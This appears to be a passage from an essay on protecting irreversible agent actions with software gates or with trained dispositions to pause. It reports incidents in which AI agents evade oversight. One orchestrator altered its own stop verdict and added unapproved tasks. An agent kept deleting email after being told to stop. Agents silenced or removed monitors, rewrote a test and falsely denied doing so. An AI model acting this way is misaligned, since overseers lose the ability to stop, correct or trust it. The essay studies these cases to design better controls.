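5. The auditor reads the log and reports anything unresolved, such as an approved script with no recorded result.

The designers added the digest and the single-use approval only after their measurements showed the system needed them. The executor itself marks each approval as used. If a separate program did this and crashed, the approval would remain valid and the script could run twice.

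The log is append-only, so programs can add entries but not change old ones. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a system that records break-ins instead of preventing them to a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in, but the owner will see the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this rarely worked on computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. The log is therefore useful only if the agent can't rewrite it.

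*Agenra* (2026) restricts approvals further. Each permit works once and names the operation, its arguments and the source of each argument. If the agent obtains the same text from a different source, it needs a new permit. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), Microsoft accepted an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" for its agent governance toolkit on 13 September 2026. "Fail-closed" means the action doesn't run if the check can't finish.

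A digest detects a change to the script but not to the database. If the reviewer approves a version on Friday that spares subscribers and matches 38,200 rows, it may match different rows by Monday. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. The company could make the approval conditional on the count by having the executor run the deletion inside a transaction and roll it back unless it removes exactly 38,200 rows. But this check would miss a change in which one customer leaves the list and another joins it, and a single weekend order that changed the count would block the whole clean-up.

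A better condition would limit the deletion to customers who are on the saved list that the reviewer approved and are still inactive on Monday. Anyone who has ordered since the review would stay in the table, and nobody would be added to the list. The reviewer would still need to have known about the subscribers on Friday, and the executor would have to check again for new subscriptions.

People will want exemptions if approval takes days. As a partial solution, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes saving the complete call, asking for approval and letting the agent do other work in the meantime. Once the approver agrees, the software resumes the saved call unchanged. This avoids most of the lost time when the tasks are independent, but not when the next task needs the result. It also makes it more common for the database to change between the time a call is saved and the time it runs.

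A pipeline needs some way to bypass the queue in an emergency. *Sovereign Execution Broker* keeps emergency human access outside the path that agents use, so an urgent repair doesn't require giving an agent permanent powers.

### What coding products enforce

Commercial coding products meet some of these conditions, but often only after a customer changes the settings. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), first published in August 2026 and revised in September, maps the documented checks for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It counts a mechanism as compelling a check if the product does not proceed without that check. Of the 18 mechanisms, 15 meet this definition, or 11 excluding the four that apply only in certain modes of use.

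They also separated checks by people from checks by software. These examples come from their map:

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work waits for the check | Approval before Devin deploys an application to its hosting service | Tests that must pass before a merge; Cursor's agent approving changes below a set risk level |
| Work can continue regardless | Advice to review changes before merging | Comments from Cursor's Bugbot; results from Devin Review |

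An automated reviewer that comments on every pull request can look much like one that can stop a merge. Farrag and Saber note that the vendors describe both in the same tone, so a team could easily believe that its reviewer can stop a merge when it can only comment.

The products differ most in how they handle merging. GitHub's agent can't approve or merge its own pull request. If no person has approved a pull request, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model checks each action, blocks the merge until someone retries it manually. Cursor can let an agent approve the pull request, and Devin recommends human review but doesn't require it.

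If a team requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who assigned the task to the agent. That person may have written a misleading instruction that caused a mistake, so a colleague is a better reviewer.

But 13 of the 15 compelling mechanisms are optional or can be bypassed, according to the vendors' own documentation. Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting for nine of the 15, and they concluded that all nine were off until somebody enabled or selected them. Some of the exemptions are for the agent itself. If a rule about who may commit blocks GitHub's agent, one suggested remedy is to add the agent to the rule's bypass list. A company that does this to finish one task may leave the exemption in place for years.

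GitHub's audit log can show that someone submitted a review, but its documented fields don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or what they examined. The log keeps these entries for 180 days, so if the clean-up script deletes subscribers a year after its review, the log will no longer show who reviewed it.

The map covers what vendors wrote, not how their products behaved in use or how teams configured them. A second person independently classified most of the 18 mechanisms and largely agreed with the original labels, but no second person checked the inferred defaults.

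### Approval by habit

A gate that only requires a person to click a button doesn't ensure that they read the change first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying attention after many requests. Anthropic's later post on making auto mode the default reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve commands out of habit, because a perfect reviewer would approve even more if 99 in 100 commands were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands is much stronger evidence of habit.

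People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated classifier because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Asking for approval of every harmless command may therefore give less protection than asking once a day.

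The best reply to this objection is to ask people for approval less often and give them more information each time. Automated checks can handle the routine commands. For the clean-up, a single request could include the plan, the number of matching rows and the number of those customers with an active subscription. An approver who sees "3,000 active subscribers" next to "delete" has a fair chance of noticing the problem, even late on a Friday.

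Those checks make mistakes too. Anthropic's classifier missed some of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it separately with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, which cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%, although it missed about 2% of the attacks it had caught before. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be different.

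A model's false refusals also do more harm when its verdict is binding, because the agent can't ignore them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This gives a wrongly blocked agent a way forward, but it hands the decision to a person, the kind of reviewer that did much worse in the experiment. A person who knows about the earlier refusals may look more closely than usual. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

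### Required steps before a change

Some rules specify what must happen before an agent makes a change. A telecoms company might require its agent to identify the customer, confirm that a bill is overdue, send a payment request and wait for the customer to accept it before taking the money. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns such a policy into a graph of required steps.

A model generated each graph in advance, and the researchers checked it against the policy by hand. While the agent talks to a customer, a separate verifier model tracks the agent's position in the graph. Before each reply, the verifier checks for evidence that the agent has completed each step, stops at the first step without it, and sends the agent an instruction for what to do next. The customer's statement is enough to establish a choice or consent, but facts such as eligibility need support from a tool result.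 If the agent tries to change an account too soon, the software removes the call before it runs.

In simulated customer service with GPT 5.4, Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, which checks only the calls that change something. The table gives the estimated share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Setting | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
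|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Online shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The gain for the shop could easily be due to chance, but the telecoms gain is very large. Much of the difference comes from the policies. By the researchers' count, 54% of the telecoms requirements must be met in a particular order, compared with less than 5% in the other two settings. An online shop can usually confirm all its requirements just before it changes an order, but a telecoms agent that guides a customer through the wrong repair has already made a mistake, even if it never tries to change the account.

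Kang and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfect, binding check guarantees that the agent follows the procedure only if the check runs before every action that could be the first departure from it. In a separate analysis of 160 telecoms runs per system, 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide reached the right result with every required step in order, compared with 17.5% without a guard and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

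The customer clean-up is more like the shop example. A gate just before deletion can check that a backup exists and that none of the customers has a subscription, regardless of the order of the agent's earlier steps. The company would need something like PolicyGuide if an earlier step could do harm, such as emailing customers before anyone had checked the list.

In one comparison, the researchers gave the agent the same graph in its instructions but removed the outside verifier and the block on early changes. Of the 19 telecoms tasks in that test that required a change, the agent reliably completed one, no more than it did without the graph. With the full system, it completed 13. Including the graph in the instructions was evidently not enough for this model, although a more capable one might follow it without enforcement.

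PolicyGuide is still only a partial gate. After removing one unauthorised call, the software stops intercepting calls until the customer's next message, and it lets the conversation continue if the verifier fails. The results therefore show the value of good guidance more than the value of a binding refusal. With the guidance, tasks took about 5.5 to 5.8 times as long, and the verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task. The researchers attribute 10 of the 18 telecoms failures they examined to the verifier sending the customer to a human too early.

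### A workflow that relied on instructions

Abdo and Brom studied a workflow with many checks but very little enforcement. They used Claude Code for nine features (separate pieces of work) in seven projects, which ranged from a numerical solver to books. They had to approve each planning stage, a reviewer agent examined the documents, and executor agents were allowed to change only the files named in their tasks. After each block of tasks, the main agent, or orchestrator, compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found an undeclared change.

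Almost all of these controls were instructions to the model they constrained. Abdo and Brom borrow the phrase "enforcement by persuasion" for this. The orchestrator ran the file checks, judged the results and wrote the log.

The agent flagged 11 of the 247 checks and stopped the work because of four. In one case, it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued. The next check came four minutes later, with no message from the authors in between.

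In the same project, the orchestrator took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace the figures in a book chapter and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved the tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited them and sent them out without asking the authors or getting another review. The authors later ordered it to restore the original figures.

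The reviewer was also less independent of the orchestrator than the design intended. The orchestrator was supposed to give the reviewer only the document's location and stage, but it added its own text to 39 of 81 recorded requests. In some of them it claimed to have already fixed earlier faults, which may lead the reviewer to check for those faults less carefully.

The executor agents behaved better. The logs show only one undeclared change that an executor left in the project folder, and the file check caught it. Instructions may have been enough for the executors, but the study did not test them without instructions. The evidence is also weaker because Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and because Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself. The orchestrator also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, so the 11 flagged checks are an undercount.

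Abdo and Brom suggest moving the file check, the stop and the reviewer's instructions into ordinary software that the model can't override. They haven't tested this. Six of the file check's 11 alarms came from a file-synchronisation program, and three involved changes that they had requested or authorised while the work was under way. If every such alarm stopped a project until somebody responded, they would probably look for a way to switch the check off. The software would first have to recognise harmless file changes and let people approve new requests while the agent is working.

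## Checks that depend on the agent's training

The orchestrator in Abdo and Brom's workflow was told to stop after a failed check, but at least once it kept going. When no software holds an action back, the pipeline depends on the agent to wait. Developers can write "wait for approval" into the prompt, the text that the scaffold sends to the model with each call. They can also train the model to have a trained disposition, which here means a tendency to pause before an irreversible step even when the prompt doesn't mention pausing.

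Suppose the company with the customer table tells its agent to ask before deleting anything, and somebody later deletes that line from the prompt. An agent that asked only because of the line will now delete rows without asking, while an agent with a trained disposition to ask would probably still do so. Instructions and dispositions aren't fully separate, since a model follows written instructions only as well as its training allows, and a prompt such as "finish this without bothering me" can weaken a disposition. But a disposition, unlike an instruction, can't disappear in the middle of a task.

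### An instruction that went missing

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and propose messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she gave the word. The instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting mail, according to her posts, quoted in Willison (2026).

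Yue blames compaction, during which she says her instruction was lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a long session fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and the software then compresses the text so that the session can continue. If Yue is right, the model was partway through cleaning up a huge inbox with no instruction to wait.

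Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent kept running commands. A comment above one of them described trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes.

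Compaction can explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after three new messages. The scaffold may have held the messages back until the model finished its current series of commands, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. If the model never received them, better training wouldn't have helped, and Yue needed a stop button that worked without the model.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports a reply from the agent that seems to contradict her explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent said that it did and that it had violated the rule. I wouldn't give this reply much weight. Her question restated the rule, and models readily agree with a user who accuses them of something. The original message may also have survived in a log that the agent could read later.

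A scaffold can guard against lost instructions by copying the user's rules word for word into the prompt after every compaction. Like the reminders that some harnesses send during a run, this keeps the rules in the agent's context, but the agent can still ignore them. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so a gate would have been simple in her case. Giving the agent permission to read messages but not delete them would have protected her inbox regardless of what the model remembered.

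### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. The agent must stay within the scope even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. Any subagents it hands work to must keep to the same scope and obey any request to stop. Users can widen the scope, but neither users nor developers can switch off the rule that the agent must respect it.

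Within the scope, the agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup, doing a trial run or writing down how to undo the change. In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to Yue's case, a user asks for help unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the agent offers to show a list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, even though this user asked for deletion, which Yue had forbidden. An agent that reliably behaved this way would probably have checked with Yue even after losing her instruction.

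The same document warns against asking so often that users approve everything out of habit. It also suggests recording the scope in a fixed format, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline, so that the platform can enforce it with ordinary software. A rule such as "spare anyone who still pays us" would have to go in the free-text field, where whether paying customers are spared depends on how the model interprets it.

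Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* discusses similar issues in less detail. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight and to take particular care before destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. A company choosing an agent can learn the developer's aims from these documents, but it needs test results to see how well the agent meets them.

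### Training an agent to pause

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only finished work, stopping to ask a question delays the task and adds nothing to the score, so training will tend to remove the habit of asking unless the grader also penalises agents for exceeding their authority.

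A made-up example shows how large the penalty for overstepping has to be. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 point and the delay from asking first subtracts 0.05 points. If the agent doesn't ask, it oversteps in 10% of attempts, and the grader notices half of those. Not asking then loses an average of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times the penalty. Asking first gives a higher average score only if the penalty is greater than 1 point, which is more than the reward for finishing. If the grader notices only one overstep in ten, the penalty has to be above 5 points. With a penalty that large, a grader that sometimes punishes runs with no overstep would teach the agent to ask about everything.

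OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, after training changes that ranged from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Because several things changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

Training for persistence may work against training to pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long tasks and was trying out internally. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that the tests before its release to staff hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring access to a limited group, the company built new tests from the failures and improved the model's training. It also added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control, so it didn't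 rely on the improved training alone.

Long tasks are harder partly because they give the agent more chances to fail. If an agent waits when it should 99% of the time, and a task requires it to wait 100 times, it will fail to wait at least once in about 63% of runs, assuming the failures are independent.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the disposition most directly, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and says it may consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply under the user's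 name.

The researchers deliberately left out any gate. The agent could take every forbidden action, but it could also complete the task without doing so. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered where the limits were. Four models attempted the tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total.

Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Even with the same model, the harness affected the rate, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14% in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third. A company that changes its harness should therefore test the agent's behaviour again, even if it keeps the model.

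Each task recreates a situation that had already led an agent astray, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work. But the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so they missed any others. About 37% of the oversteps came in tasks where the unauthorised action, such as reacting to one's own pull request, did no direct harm to safety or privacy.

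Neither skill nor effort seems to reduce overstepping. Combinations that completed more tasks didn't overstep any less, and the overall rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Developers may have trained their models harder against attacks than against ordinary pressures, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

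Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others, and the difference persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. This fits the idea that asking prevents mistakes, but agents may also be more likely both to ask and to stay within bounds when they are being cautious. If so, forcing a careless agent to ask would achieve less.

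The simulated user was also more helpful than real users tend to be. It answered at once and refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, while real users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. An agent that asks a tired person may get permission for something it should not do. Real answers can also take hours, so an agent that asks freely in this test might ask less often when it has to wait. Even with the simulated user, agents still took an unauthorised action in one in seven of the runs where they asked a question.

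### Skipped checkpoints

The tasks in that study mostly did not state the limits of the agent's authority. Coding teams often do state them, for example by telling the agent to present a plan and wait for approval before editing any files. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow such procedures. It used 16 scenarios, many of them based on interviews with programmers about their recent work, and ran each one with a relaxed simulated user and an irritable one. Another model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the full record of each run.

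At least 15 of the 32 reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reported skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, or failures to stop at a required checkpoint. In some runs the agent jumped from step 2 to step 8, and in others it began editing while it was supposed to be exploring the code. The count includes both serious and minor failures. An agent that reports on one step and begins the next in the same message breaks its instructions, but does much less damage than one that edits files without approval.

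Those figures cover a single model from the lower half of the ranking. It scored 52 out of 100 for following instructions, while Opus 4.7 scored 75 in the same harness. The scores also depend on a model's judgment. Podivilov and colleagues say that in small informal trials the judging model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they haven't yet measured this properly.

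Their comparisons of DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash show how an overall score can hide whether an agent waits. Pro was significantly better at following instructions, especially at pausing where required and staying out of files it shouldn't touch. Flash broke these instructions more often but finished more work, and the two had almost the same overall score. A company choosing on that score alone might well pick Flash, which is also faster, without realising that it is more likely to continue past a checkpoint when it should wait.

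GPT-5.5 was often better than Opus 4.7 at the visible parts of a procedure, including waiting for the user's confirmation, but Opus was better at preserving what the user wanted. In the customer clean-up, an agent like GPT-5.5 would be more likely to stop and show its deletion command, while an agent like Opus would be more likely to write a command that spares subscribers. Stopping is probably more useful if a good reviewer checks the command, but if the reviewer approves everything, the company is better off with the agent that understands the task.

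### Instructions read as permission

An agent can also notice a rule, think about it and decide that it doesn't apply. In October 2026, OpenAI described two such cases from inside the company, which Zorz (2026) covers in detail in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work in systems where a monitor looked for misbehaviour and alerted people.

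In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn feedback from a Slack channel into test tasks, and told it not to post anything in Slack while it searched. The monitor later stalled. The agent at first decided that the ban on posting didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, which the subagent did by emptying their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was alerted to them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

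In the second case, a user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a system's design from an existing pull request. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it softened this rule to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. The agent and its subagent both took the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked directly, the agent falsely said it hadn't removed the monitor.

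In the second case, the rule survived the handover in a weaker form. Compaction and delegation carry the same risk, because in both a model or program rewrites the instructions and the next call sees only the new version. Passing critical rules to subagents word for word, as a scaffold can after compaction, might have prevented the second case. It would not have helped in the first, where the agent had the exact wording and still stretched a ban on posting in Slack to cover safety alerts.

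OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authority. This may well be true on average, but the incident shows that an improved model can still be unreliable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were trying too hard to finish, but has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to test whether the models misunderstand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it.

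OpenAI added enforcement without waiting for that answer. Zorz reports that the automated reviewer the company already required for its internal coding agents now has specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI had also found several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new program without a monitor attached. It plans to automatically shut down any program that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements, even if an agent decides the program doesn't need monitoring.

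### The case for gates and the case for dispositions

One argument for enforcement is that a gate works whatever the agent has concluded. An agent can lose an instruction or reason its way around it, but without a password for changing the customer table, it can't delete the rows. A gate is also fairly easy to test. A developer can send it a forbidden command and see whether it blocks the command, and the result will still hold after the company replaces the model.

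The usual objection to a gate is that it covers only the routes somebody thought of. Restricting the agent's permissions makes the problem smaller, because the company then has to find every credential the agent could reach, such as the stray token at PocketOS, instead of listing every harmful action. Finding every credential is still difficult in a large company.

A trained disposition may prevent harmful actions that the gates miss. An agent that has learned to ask before destroying anything valuable could apply that habit to a backup tool its developers never mentioned. The PocketOS agent would only have needed to stop and ask whether it should use a token that nobody had given it. A good disposition would also help with judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether 3,000 customers with no recent orders look suspicious.

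But a disposition comes from examples too, and nobody knows in advance how far a model will generalise from them. The study's 44 cases included ordinary office pressures, and all the tested models sometimes gave way. If the training mostly covered deleting files and sending emails, the agent may not recognise that restoring an old backup over a live table also destroys data. A disposition may stop an action taken by a route nobody listed, whereas a gate that works as designed will stop the action on any route it covers.

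Testing a disposition is also much harder. To be 95% confident that an agent fails to wait in fewer than 0.1% of cases, a company would need about 3,000 tests with no failures. The results would apply only to that model, in that harness, on similar tasks. A model may also behave better in what looks like a test than in real work. The *Model Spec* tells models to act as if side effects are real even when they are probably in a simulation, partly so that tests measure what will happen in use, but a model may not follow that instruction.

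A disposition to accept refusals makes every existing gate more effective, so I think some advocates of enforcement go too far when they conclude that dispositions aren't worth much. After a refusal, one agent asks for help and another looks for a different way to get the same result. The second agent responds to every refusal by searching for a route without a gate, so the company's list of routes has to be much more complete to contain it.

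### What gets through both

Suppose 5% of the company's agent actions take routes without a gate, and that the agent fails to wait for approval 1% of the time. An action goes unchecked only if both happen. If the failures are independent, the share of unchecked actions is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, which is 5 in every 10,000. With gates alone it would be 500, and with the disposition alone 100. (An agent that waits may still get a bad answer, so a checked action isn't necessarily a safe one.)

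Independence is a strong assumption. The failure rate that matters is the one on ungated routes, where the agent could fail to wait much more often than it does on average. The table keeps the average failure rate at 1% and changes only where the failures happen.

| Share of failures on ungated routes | Failure rate on those routes | Actions that go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1% | 0.05% |
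| 25% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 1% |

In the last row, the gates add nothing to the agent's disposition to wait, because the agent waits on every route that has a gate and fails to wait only on routes without one. The company therefore has 20 times as many unchecked actions as it expected, even though both of its original figures were correct.

There is good reason to expect some clustering. A route usually lacks a gate because nobody thought of that route, and the people who trained and tested the agent may have missed it too. The monitoring failures at OpenAI followed this pattern. The company required monitoring of the programs that agents launched but had a gap in enforcing the requirement, and agents launched several programs without monitoring. Mistakes could also cluster on the gated routes, if an agent learns that a gate will catch its mistakes there and takes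 more care elsewhere. The unchecked share would then be below 0.05%.

The 5% isn't fixed either, because the agent chooses its routes. Suppose the gates refuse 2% of all actions. If the agent looks for another way after one refusal in ten, and finds an ungated route half the time, then a further 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%, of all actions go through unchecked routes after a reviewer has rejected them. This is twice the share that goes unchecked under independence.

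Clustering also changes how much new gates are worth. If one action in a thousand is harmful and costs $200,000, as in the deletion example, unchecked actions cost an average of 10 cents per action under independence and $2 in the fully clustered case. This assumes that unchecked actions are no more harmful than others, which is optimistic. Adding gates to half of the ungated routes would save 5 cents per action under independence. In the fully clustered case, it would save $1 per action, provided the agent doesn't start failing elsewhere.

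A company can't tell from its ordinary logs which case it is in. A gate refuses and records an agent's attempt to act without approval, but on an ungated route the action succeeds and looks like any other in the logs. A 1% failure rate calculated from refusals therefore covers only the gated routes, where the gate blocks failures before they do harm.

To estimate the rate on the other routes, the company would have to test them directly. It could make a private copy of its systems, leave a forgotten credential or an unguarded backup tool where the agent will find it, and count how often the agent uses it without asking. If the true rate is 20%, 50 tests should produce about ten failures. To be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, the company would need about 300 tests with no failures, and if the true rate is 1%, it would probably see a few failures in that many tests.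 The company can immediately add a gate to each route it identifies during planning, so the tests should focus on whether the agent is as careful with unfamiliar routes as with familiar ones.
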